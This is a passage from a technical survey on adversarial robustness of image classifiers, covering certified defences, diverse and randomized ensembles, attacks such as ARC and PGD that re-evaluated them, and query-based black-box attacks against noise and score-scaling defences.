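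These results also apply to $\ell_\infty$ budgets, since a change within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, choosing the best model for that radius, so at least that share withstands every $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that use other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, and mentions several negative results on the method.

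### Whether diverse members help

Most ensemble defences have no certificate. They rely instead on members making different mistakes, so that a perturbation that fools one member should not fool the others, which will outvote it. This assumes that adversarial examples transfer poorly between members.

Poor transfer matters most against a black-box attacker, who attacks a substitute network and hopes the same perturbation fools the real system. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) included a diversity-trained ensemble in its tests for this reason. A white-box attacker doesn't rely on transfer and can search for a perturbation that fools several members at once. In the example with directions 120° apart, a perturbation computed for member 1 makes the other two members more certain of the right answer, but another perturbation of length just over 2 makes the majority vote wrong.

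Diversity still raised the necessary perturbation length in that example from 1 to 2. How much it can help depends on the angles between the members' gradients. If $M$ linear members have equal margins and perpendicular gradients of equal length, the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that fools their average score is $\sqrt{M}$ times as long as for one member. Eight members give a factor of 2.8, and a factor of 8 would take 64 members. The factor can be larger if the gradients point in partly opposite directions, but the gradients of separately trained networks may not even be perpendicular. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that standard PGD found examples that fooled all members of an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks at once, and attributes this to their shared architecture.

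*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was the first broad test of combined defences. It studied three systems, two built from components meant to complement each other and a third that combined three unrelated defences. An attacker who knew the whole system could fool all three with small perturbations. The researchers concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one.

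Designers could reply that these combinations were too small, as *ATHENA* (2020) argues. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combines them by voting or in other ways. No set of two or three transformations worked against every attack, but different transformations helped against different attacks, so the paper proposes using more of them. This evidence shows that particular perturbations fail on some members, but it leaves open whether another perturbation could fool most of them and defeat the defence.

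Pang and colleagues tried to create diversity during training, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). The members of an accurate ensemble have to agree on the right class, so the method makes them disagree about the others. It removes the right class from each member's probabilities, scales the remaining vector to length one, and puts these vectors side by side in a matrix $\tilde{M}_{\setminus y}$. The diversity is

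$$\mathbb{ED} = \det\left(\tilde{M}_{\setminus y}^{\top}\tilde{M}_{\setminus y}\right)$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two members it equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors. Suppose that both give the right class a probability of 0.9 in a four-class problem. If both divide the rest as 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, the diversity is 0. If one of them prefers a different wrong class and divides it as 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01, the diversity is 0.93. Training rewards the logarithm of this quantity, together with the entropy of the ensemble's prediction. Pang and colleagues call this reward the adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) regularizer.

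They expected this disagreement to make attacks transfer less between the members. But the formula measures outputs at the training images, and two members can rank the wrong classes differently there yet both misclassify an image when it is perturbed in the same direction. Because the vectors are scaled to length one, the diversity can also be high when the wrong classes have almost no probability.

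In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, including this one, although the original evaluators had already used adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that evaluators have to design the attack for each defence and cannot automate it.

Two years later, Yu and colleagues had more success with a general method, at least within the narrower class of diverse ensembles. They tested ADP, two methods that push the members' gradients apart, and one that trains each member on adversarial examples made for another. Established attacks, including AutoAttack, greatly overestimated the robustness of these ensembles. The attack in *MORA* reduced the robust accuracy of most of them to 0% or near it at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both well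 below the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031).

Error-correcting codes offer another way to use diverse members. Each member answers one yes-or-no question about the image, and each class has its own string of expected answers. The system picks the class whose string differs from the actual answers in the fewest places. If every pair of strings differs in at least five places, two wrong members cannot change the result. But one perturbation may cause more errors than the code can correct. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier version of this approach as not robust. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that earlier versions were limited, but found redesigned code ensembles more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles. Adversarial training made these ensembles still more robust, so the final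 robustness did not come from diversity alone.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) revived the argument from diversity, with much stronger claims, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They built an ensemble from the layers of a single network. They had noticed that when a perturbation made the last layers mistake a dog for a car, the middle layers' representation stayed largely dog-like. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each had most of their effect near the layer they targeted.

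Their system has three parts:

- It shrinks a CIFAR image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges these versions again, and stacks them with the original into an input with 12 channels. Each version also receives random noise, a random shift, and small random changes of contrast and colour.
- A linear classifier on each layer of the network produces its own scores for all the classes.
- A rule called CrossMax combines these scores.

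The random changes mean that this is not strictly a fixed ensemble, so attackers also face the noise discussed in earlier sections.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to keep one badly fooled member from dominating the average score. The rule subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, then subtracts the highest value any member gives each class from all the values for that class. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when the members are layers. In the example below, an attacker has completely fooled the last of three members.

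| | True class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, scores | 4 | 0 |
| Member 2, scores | 5 | 0 |
| Member 3, scores | 0 | 20 |
| Average score | 3 | 6.7 |
| Member 1, after subtraction | 0 | −4 |
| Member 2, after subtraction | 0 | −5 |
| Member 3, after subtraction | −20 | 0 |
| Median (CrossMax) | 0 | −4 |

CrossMax gives the right answer here, while averaging the scores gives the wrong one. But CrossMax also discards most of the gradient. The true class's value of 0 is a score minus itself, so it has no gradient, and the wrong class's −4 depends only on member 1. The gradient therefore gives an attacker no information about member 2 until the ranking changes, at which point the gradient changes abruptly. Random noise in the input can also change the ranking from one pass to the next.

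In a test on ten ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, robust accuracy was 4% with a plain median, 22% with both subtractions, and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order. The networks were the same throughout, so the gain came from the combining rule alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very unlikely that masked gradients were responsible. The test cannot settle this, because robust accuracy would rise whether the rule resisted outliers or misled the attack.

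They evaluated the complete system with AutoAttack's mode for random models at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The version without adversarial training combined three networks, each itself an ensemble of its layers. Its robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10, measured on 128 images, and 48% on CIFAR-100, measured on 512. The best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard had 74% and 43%. With light adversarial training, the system reached 78% and 51%.

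Another reason for caution is that the published table lists 37% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after the last attack in the suite, while the headline figure is 48%. The higher number appears to come from running the finished adversarial images through the system again with new noise. If so, about one image in nine was misclassified during the attack but classified correctly afterwards, which suggests that the attack averaged too few passes.

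Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr responded in November 2024 with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which initially reported reducing robust accuracy almost to zero. Their attack refined the perturbation over up to 20 rounds of PGD. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the code measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could grow to 160/255 after 20. Each round stayed within the limit, so checking rounds separately would not have revealed the error, but comparing the final image with the original would have. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error within days of hearing about it.

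Fort also reported that a correctly bounded attack left the model with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He called this figure preliminary, and it came from a stronger model than the public demonstration version used in the first attack.

The corrected evaluation, from February 2025, still found that the defence was mostly masking its gradients. It describes a spiky loss surface, where the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. This suggests that an attack needs to average gradients over enough noisy copies to get a stable direction. It can also replace CrossMax with a smoother rule, such as averaged scores, when computing gradients. The resulting input then has to be tested on the real system.

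| Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, no adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Re-evaluation, before the stronger attack | 62% | 48% |
| Re-evaluation, under the stronger attack | 11% | 14% |
| Leading adversarially trained model in 2024 | 74% | 43% |

The re-evaluation's starting figure for CIFAR-10 is ten points below the original claim, so the two groups probably did not test the same system under the same conditions. Fort's 20% may also differ from the 14% because of the model, the attack or both. All these figures are upper limits on robustness, and the 11% is below the 24% that Salman and colleagues certified for CIFAR-10 in 2019.

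The defence had also seemed credible because attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class instead of meaningless noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hypothesised that a model with this property will also be robust. The re-evaluation is evidence against this hypothesis. At a lecture, however, Fort showed the audience two images from successful, correctly bounded attacks, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same class as the model. Fort suggested that such cases should perhaps not count as failures.

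Two chosen images cannot show how common this is, but the leaderboard gives a rough upper limit. If an adversarially trained model really classifies 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under every perturbation of 8/255, those images remain recognisable as their original class. Changes that would also mislead a person could then explain failures on at most about a quarter of the images, but the ensemble failed on 89%.

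## Ensembles that pick one member at random

A randomized ensemble draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ to answer a query, so each query takes one forward pass however many members there are. At an altered input $x'$ with true class $y$, its expected accuracy is

$$A(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \, \mathbb{1}[f_i(x') = y]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if member $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes $A$ as low as possible. An evaluator can compute $A$ exactly by running every member once, so the gradients contain no sampling noise. Robust accuracy in this section is the average of $A$ over the attacked inputs. It counts an attack that works half the time as half an error, even if the attacker could try again.

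Averaging the same members can give a very different result from picking one at random. Suppose two members are each wrong on a different half of the inputs, and members have larger margins when they are wrong than when they are right. Averaging their scores then gives the wrong answer on every input, while picking one at random gives the right answer half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. Averaging has no such guarantee, though they add that this doesn't make averaged ensembles inherently more vulnerable.

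### The argument from game theory

An attacker can compute the best perturbation against a single fixed classifier. But if the defender picks at random between two classifiers that fail under different perturbations, the attacker has to choose which one to fool before the pick is made. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example in which every attack on the randomized classifier fails with probability one half.

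*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game of this kind for two-class problems. The attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but does not randomize. The attacker also incurs a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, for either the share of inputs altered or the average size of the changes.

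They first proved that no deterministic classifier and attack can both be best responses to each other. The best attack moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The strip those inputs leave then contains only inputs of the other class, so the defender gains by relabelling the strip. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

They then proved that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture of it and the best response to the attack on it gives the attacker a lower penalised score. In their example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training reduces this to seven. An equal mixture reduces it to an average of 6.5, because the attack always succeeds on two points and succeeds half the time on nine others.

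The theorem depends heavily on the penalty. In the version that penalizes each altered input, the added classifier must have a probability below $\lambda$. The attacker then gains less from fooling only that classifier than it loses to the penalty, so it does not try. If $\lambda$ is zero, as in an ordinary PGD evaluation, no probability meets the requirement and the theorem does not apply.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) limits the game between attacker and defender to a finite list of known attacks and defences, then uses linear programming to find the best probabilities for choosing among the defences. These probabilities may not be the best against attacks outside the list.

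### A result that was too good

Pinot and colleagues built their ensemble from two networks. They trained the first on adversarial examples in the usual way and the second, by ordinary training, on adversarial examples made for the first. The first network answered 80% of queries. On CIFAR-10 they reported:

| Test | One adversarially trained network | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 83% | 80% |
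| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.031 | 42% | 55% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ budget 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ budget 0.8 | 35% | 53% |

Both attacks were adaptive and used exact expectations over the two members, but the result is still doubtful. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network in the table, PGD would reduce the ensemble's accuracy to at most $0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 54\%$, even if the second network were always right. The same calculation gives 48% for the last row. The attacks on the whole ensemble were therefore weaker than an attack on one member.

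### Why averaged gradients fail

Suppose an ensemble takes a one-dimensional input $x$ and has two equally likely members, whose margins for the true class are $1 + x$ and $1 - x$. Both members are right at $x = 0$, but their gradients there are equal and opposite, so their average is zero and PGD does not move. With a budget of 2, the attacker could go to $x = 2$, where the second member's margin is $-1$ and the ensemble is wrong half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, used a general version of this example to prove that PGD on the expected loss can miss an existing adversarial example.

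PGD succeeds here from a random starting point if it follows the gradient of the mean loss. Slightly to the right of zero, the second member is less confident, so its loss has the larger gradient and the attack keeps moving right. Random starts don't help an attack on the averaged scores, because the average margin is 1 everywhere.

PGD can also move steadily towards a point that fools no member of the ensemble. Suppose that two linear members have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and margins of 0.9, and that the $\ell_2$ budget is 1. Using the whole budget against one member lowers its margin by 1, which fools it. Moving diagonally lowers each margin by only 0.71, so both members still classify the input correctly.

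| Perturbation of length 1 | Mean of the losses | Average probability of the true class | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards one member's boundary | 0.54 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Diagonal | 0.60 | 0.55 | 100% |

The diagonal has both the higher mean of the losses and the higher loss of the mean prediction, so choosing between these two targets does not solve the problem. More random starts don't solve it either, because the best point by either measure is a failed attack. This is consistent with the 2022 paper's results on a CIFAR-10 ensemble, where robust accuracy was 61.10% with no random start, 62.80% with one, and 62.95% with ten, even though the extra restarts can only raise the expected loss.

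The diagonal would be the right attack direction against a fixed ensemble that averages its members' scores. In the example, that ensemble withstands every perturbation of length 1, but picking one of the same members at random lets a perturbation of that length cause an error 50% of the time.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general, even when the members are linear two-class classifiers, if the number of members grows with the dimension of the data. Practical attacks therefore have to search for a good set of members to fool without trying every combination.

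### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), checks the expected accuracy directly and uses gradients only to propose changes. For linear members with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Sort the members from most to least likely, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, find the distance $\zeta$ to its decision boundary and the direction $g$ that reaches the boundary soonest.
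3. Add $\beta g$ to the current perturbation and rescale the result to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Run all the members on the altered input. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every member has had a turn.

If the boundary is within the budget, the attack chooses

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - \zeta}\,|\zeta - d| + \rho$$

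where $d$ is how far the current perturbation has already moved towards this boundary (negative if it has moved away) and $\rho$ is a small positive constant. This makes $\beta$ large enough to fool the member whatever the previous perturbation was.

In the perpendicular example, where PGD failed, the attack succeeds by first using the whole budget on member 1, which lowers expected accuracy to 50%. For member 2, $\zeta = 0.9$ and $d = 0$, so $\beta$ is about 9 and the perturbation turns almost entirely towards member 2. Member 2 is now fooled, but member 1 is correct again, so expected accuracy stays at 50%.

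Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if all the linear members classify an input correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds such a perturbation, though not necessarily the best one. If both margins in the example are 0.6 instead of 0.9, the diagonal fools both members, but one cycle of ARC again ends by fooling only member 2. PGD on the expected loss finds the diagonal. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each input.

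In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) define two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and show that existing attacks do not have both. Their own attack, first introduced in their 2023 preprint *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, has theoretical guarantees for mixtures of linear classifiers in two-class problems.

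For neural networks, ARC approximates each member by a linear function at the current point and aims for the nearest boundary with another class. This version, which the guarantee does not cover, cycles through the members 20 times for small images and 50 times for ImageNet.

### What the attack found

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the two-member defence and chose the probabilities that performed best under PGD on the expected loss (the EOT attack). These probabilities sent about 90% of queries to the first member. The table shows robust accuracy for residual networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The single network is the ensemble's first member.

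| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Ensemble, EOT-based PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

ARC removed the whole apparent gain on all four datasets. With four other architectures on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 14 to 15 percentage points lower under ARC than under EOT-based PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of picking each member, and the ensemble was most robust under ARC when it always picked the first.

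"Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles" concluded that the ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, but it compared ARC on the ensemble with PGD on the single network. With ARC on both, the ensemble's robust accuracy is only one to two points lower on three datasets and three points higher on SVHN. The lead on SVHN is not real, because the ensemble's second member had 0% robust accuracy. An attacker could fool the first member on the 51% of inputs where that was possible and the second member on the other 49%. The members are picked with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the ensemble's robust accuracy would be about $0.9 \times 49\% + 0.1 \times 51\% = 49\%$.

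The same calculation with ordinary PGD on each member gives at most 46.5% for the CIFAR-10 ensemble, so attacking the members separately would have revealed most of the error in the 61.1% figure without any new algorithm.

Ensembles whose members were trained to have different weaknesses did even worse. In a three-member ensemble of this kind, each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, but almost none of those made for itself. The randomized ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.4% under EOT-based PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

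### When a random draw beats the best member

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a randomized ensemble can help against an attacker who pays no penalty. With two members, every input falls into one of five groups:

| Within the budget, the attacker can fool | Share of inputs | Chance of error under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either member, but never both at once | $p_1$ | The larger of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ |
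| Both at once | $p_2$ | 1 |
| Only member 1 | $p_3$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| Only member 2 | $p_4$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| Neither | $p_5$ | 0 |

Let $\eta_i$ be the risk of member $i$, the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool it. With equal probabilities, the ensemble's risk is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p_1\right)$$

This is lower than the better member's risk exactly when $p_1 > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Otherwise, the defender does at least as well by always using the better member. For example, if the members' risks are 50% and 60%, the ensemble's risk is 45% when $p_1$ is 20%, but 52.5% when $p_1$ is 5%, which is worse than the better member alone. Using both members with unequal probabilities is never the only optimum, which contradicts the reported advantage of a 90/10 split.

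The condition is hard to meet if the second member has no robustness, since $p_1$ must then exceed $1 - \eta_1$. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble above, $\eta_1$ under ARC is 57.6%, so $p_1$ would have to exceed 42.4%. This would require that, on about three quarters of the inputs where the attacker can fool the first member, no perturbation could fool both. The ensemble does meet a simpler necessary condition, that the number of members be at least $1/\eta_1$, because $1/0.576$ is less than 2, although Dbouk and Shanbhag state that the two-member defence violates it.

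If the members are sorted from lowest risk to highest and $\eta_k$ is the risk of the $k$th member, the ensemble's risk cannot be lower than the smallest of the values $\eta_k/k$. An ensemble of five members with a risk of 58% each could in principle have a risk as low as 11.6%. Real ensembles have a much higher risk than this bound, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools the others.

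Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, around this theory. It trains the first member adversarially and each later one on adversarial examples against the whole randomized ensemble, adjusting the probabilities along the way. The results for CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255 were:

| Network | One member | Several, trained independently | Several, trained with BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
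| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

All the networks were adversarially trained, and most of the gain came from using several of them rather than from BARRE. The more practical benefit is the saving in computation, since four ResNet-18 members trained with BARRE were about as robust as a fixed ensemble of four (52.13% against 52.15%) but needed a quarter of the computation per query. These figures are still upper bounds on robustness, because ARC has no guarantee for neural networks.

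### Whether the randomness is necessary

Researchers still propose defences of this type. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines classifier randomization with ensemble learning. For two-class problems, a deterministic classifier could do as well, according to *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), which also describes the family of deterministic classifiers in which to look for one.

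With two classes, some fixed rule is always at least as robust as the randomized ensemble. Let $v$ be the probability of drawing a member that answers "class 1". For an input of class 1, the best attack on the randomized ensemble minimizes $v$, and the chance of error is 1 minus that minimum. A fixed rule can instead answer "class 1" whenever $v$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The attacker can fool this rule if the minimum of $v$ is at most $t$. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is also 1 minus the minimum. The same reasoning works for the other class. The randomized ensemble's risk is therefore the average of the threshold rules' risks, and at least one rule has a risk no higher than that average. That rule has to run every member, however, so drawing one at random still takes less computation.

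With three or more classes, randomness can reduce the lowest achievable risk. Suppose three equally common inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, belong to different classes. The attacker can move any two of them to a shared point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier can give each shared point only one label. If it protects $a$ at both of its shared points, it fails on $b$ at one and on $c$ at the other. It can therefore protect at most one input, so its risk is at least two thirds. The defender can instead pick one of two classifiers with equal probability. The first gives the point shared by $a$ and $b$ the class of $a$, the point shared by $b$ and $c$ the class of $b$, and the point shared by $c$ and $a$ the class of $c$. The second gives each point the class of the other input that shares it. For every input, the attacker can fool either classifier alone, but no single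 perturbation fools both, so the risk is one half.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases and constructs several data distributions where randomizing significantly lowers the optimal risk. The analysis covers discrete distributions, so it does not show how often natural images have this structure.

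## Estimating gradients from the outputs of a random model

An attacker usually has only black-box access to a deployed service and so cannot use backpropagation. The attacker has to learn from queries how the output changes with the input, and each query may cost money or attract attention. Random outputs make each query less informative, and since 2021 several defences have added randomness for this purpose alone.

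### Attacks that use only queries

A *score-based* attack uses the scores or probabilities that the service returns, while a *decision-based* attack uses only the predicted class and typically needs far more queries. Most score-based attacks try to lower $f(x)$, the true class's margin over the strongest wrong class, measured in scores or probabilities.

One approach estimates the gradient from finite differences. The attacker draws a vector $u$ of standard normal random numbers, one for each pixel value, takes a small step $h$ in that direction and computes

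$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(x+hu) - f(x)}{h}\,u$$

The fraction estimates the slope of $f$ along $u$. For small $h$, the average of $\hat{g}$ over many directions is close to the gradient, but a single direction gives little information about the gradient for an image with 3,072 values. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) ran natural evolution strategies (NES), an early attack of this kind, on CIFAR-10 with 30 directions per step.

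Random search uses no gradient. It proposes a change to the image, queries the model with the altered image and keeps the change if the margin fell. The Square Attack proposes square patches at random positions. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image that Dashtbani and colleagues tested, after 115 queries on average.

### What noise costs the attacker

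Both methods depend on the difference between two answers. If each answer contains independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has noise of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, while the signal is $h$ times the slope $s$. Averaging over $n$ repeated pairs divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so noise and signal are equal when

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{(hs)^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, $h = 0.01$ and $s = 0.1$, the signal is 0.001 and the noise 0.014, so the attacker needs 200 pairs, or 400 queries, for one direction. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference averaged over those pairs still has the wrong sign 16% of the time. A single pair gives the wrong sign 47% of the time, which is close to chance.

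An attacker who estimates a gradient should not spend queries on repeats, however. Suppose the attacker can afford $N$ pairs for one estimate and queries each direction $n$ times. For an input with $d$ values, the squared error, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is about

$$\frac{d}{N}\left(n + \frac{2\sigma^2}{h^2\|\nabla f\|^2}\right)$$

If the gradient has length 0.1, the second term in brackets is 200. Repeating every direction 200 times gives an error of $400d/N$, compared with $201d/N$ when each direction is used only once. New directions average out the noise as repeats do, and they also provide new information about the gradient.

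Random search benefits more from repeated queries, because it accepts or rejects each direction separately. If it compares every output with the lowest one so far, a single output that is low by chance can also block later improvements. If the outputs were pure noise, such a search would accept about seven changes in its first 1,000 queries and about two more in the next 9,000.

### Larger steps and small input noise

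A larger step strengthens the signal without adding noise. Raising $h$ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the number of query pairs needed in the example from 200 to two. Querying on both sides of the image, at $x + hu$ and $x - hu$, doubles the signal and divides the number of pairs needed by four.

The step can't be too large, because the slope changes along it. If the slope changes at a rate of 1 per unit of $h$, a one-sided difference contains an extra $h^2/2$. At $h = 0.1$ this is half as large as the signal, and at $h = 0.2$ it equals the signal. Increasing the step therefore improves the estimate only until curvature overtakes noise as the main source of error, after which it makes the estimate worse.

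Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding a little noise to each input could neutralize most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, objected that such work overestimated the protection small noise gives, because attackers can take larger steps.

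If the defender adds normal noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to every pixel value, the output noise is approximately $\nu\|\nabla f\|$. The typical signal is $h\|\nabla f\|$, so the length of the gradient cancels and the number of pairs becomes $2(\nu/h)^2$. Only the ratio of $\nu$ to the attacker's step $h$ matters, as Qin and colleagues also found in their analysis. When $\nu$ and $h$ were both 0.01, NES failed on almost none of the CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, though, raising $h$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

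They also let the attacker average several outputs for each query (EOT without gradients). The table gives success rates, converted from their failure rates, for $\nu = 0.02$, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack and dataset | Single answers | 5 averaged | 10 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| NES, ImageNet | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
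| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

Averaging helped the Square Attack much more than NES, which fits the argument about repeats. Qin's group concluded that averaging has a limited effect against their defence. But NES used a step of only 0.001 in this test, and at that ratio it would need 800 pairs by the formula, so averaging ten outputs could not do much. The group's theorem on averaging doesn't prove their conclusion either, because it gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, which can be high even when the error is small.

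Tuning the step and the number of averaged outputs for each attack made the defence look much weaker. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%, yet NES still succeeded on 95% of images and the Square Attack on 88%. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images allowed noise of 0.05, which lowered the Square Attack's success rate to 62%. Adversarial training without noise lowered it to 50%, and adversarial training with noise of 0.05 lowered it to 27%, with 87.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

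### Noise inside the network

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to the outputs of hidden layers instead. The output noise then depends on how sensitive the margin is to those hidden features, while the signal still depends on its sensitivity to the pixels. These two sensitivities no longer cancel, so the defender can look for a layer where noise disrupts the attack more for the same loss of accuracy.

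Their analysis shows that random search makes more wrong decisions as the ratio of noise to signal grows, but the effect levels off. For normally distributed signal and noise, the probability of a wrong decision is $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\text{noise}/\text{signal})$. This is 25% when the two are equal and 47% when the noise is ten times as large, and it never exceeds 50%.

On ImageNet, 10,000 queries of the Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG19, a convolutional network, to zero. Accuracy under the attack was 22.2% with feature noise and 17.8% with input noise, and each defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three percentage points. A vision transformer with feature noise kept 69.1% accuracy. The next table shows robust accuracy for a VGG19 on CIFAR-10, again after 10,000 queries. SignHunter is an attack that searches over the signs of the pixel changes.

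| Attack | Input noise, single answers | Input noise, 10 averaged | Feature noise, single answers | Feature noise, 10 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Feature noise was the better defence throughout, but an attacker who averaged ten answers removed more than half of its protection against both search attacks without using more queries in total. Averaging weakened NES because the repeated queries left it fewer steps.

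Noise on inputs or features can also change the predicted class, so it disrupts decision-based attacks. Under the decision-based attack SignFlip, the same kind of network kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, compared with 6.4% undefended. The averaging tests covered only score-based attacks, so they did not measure how much a decision-based attacker would gain by repeating queries and taking the majority answer.

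### Random scaling of the scores

For each query, Random Logit Scaling, the 2026 defence by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the scores by the same random positive number $m$, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. In the earlier softmax example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class's probability of 0.67 becomes 0.51 with $m = 0.5$ and almost 1 with $m = 10$. The ranking never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, but the probabilities become less reliable as measures of confidence.

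With single answers and a limit of 10,000 queries, the wider range held the Square Attack to a 43% success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 71% for feature noise and 79% for input noise of 0.02. Averaging changed the picture:

| Defence | Single answers | 10 averaged | 25 averaged | 100 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.01$ | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
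| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

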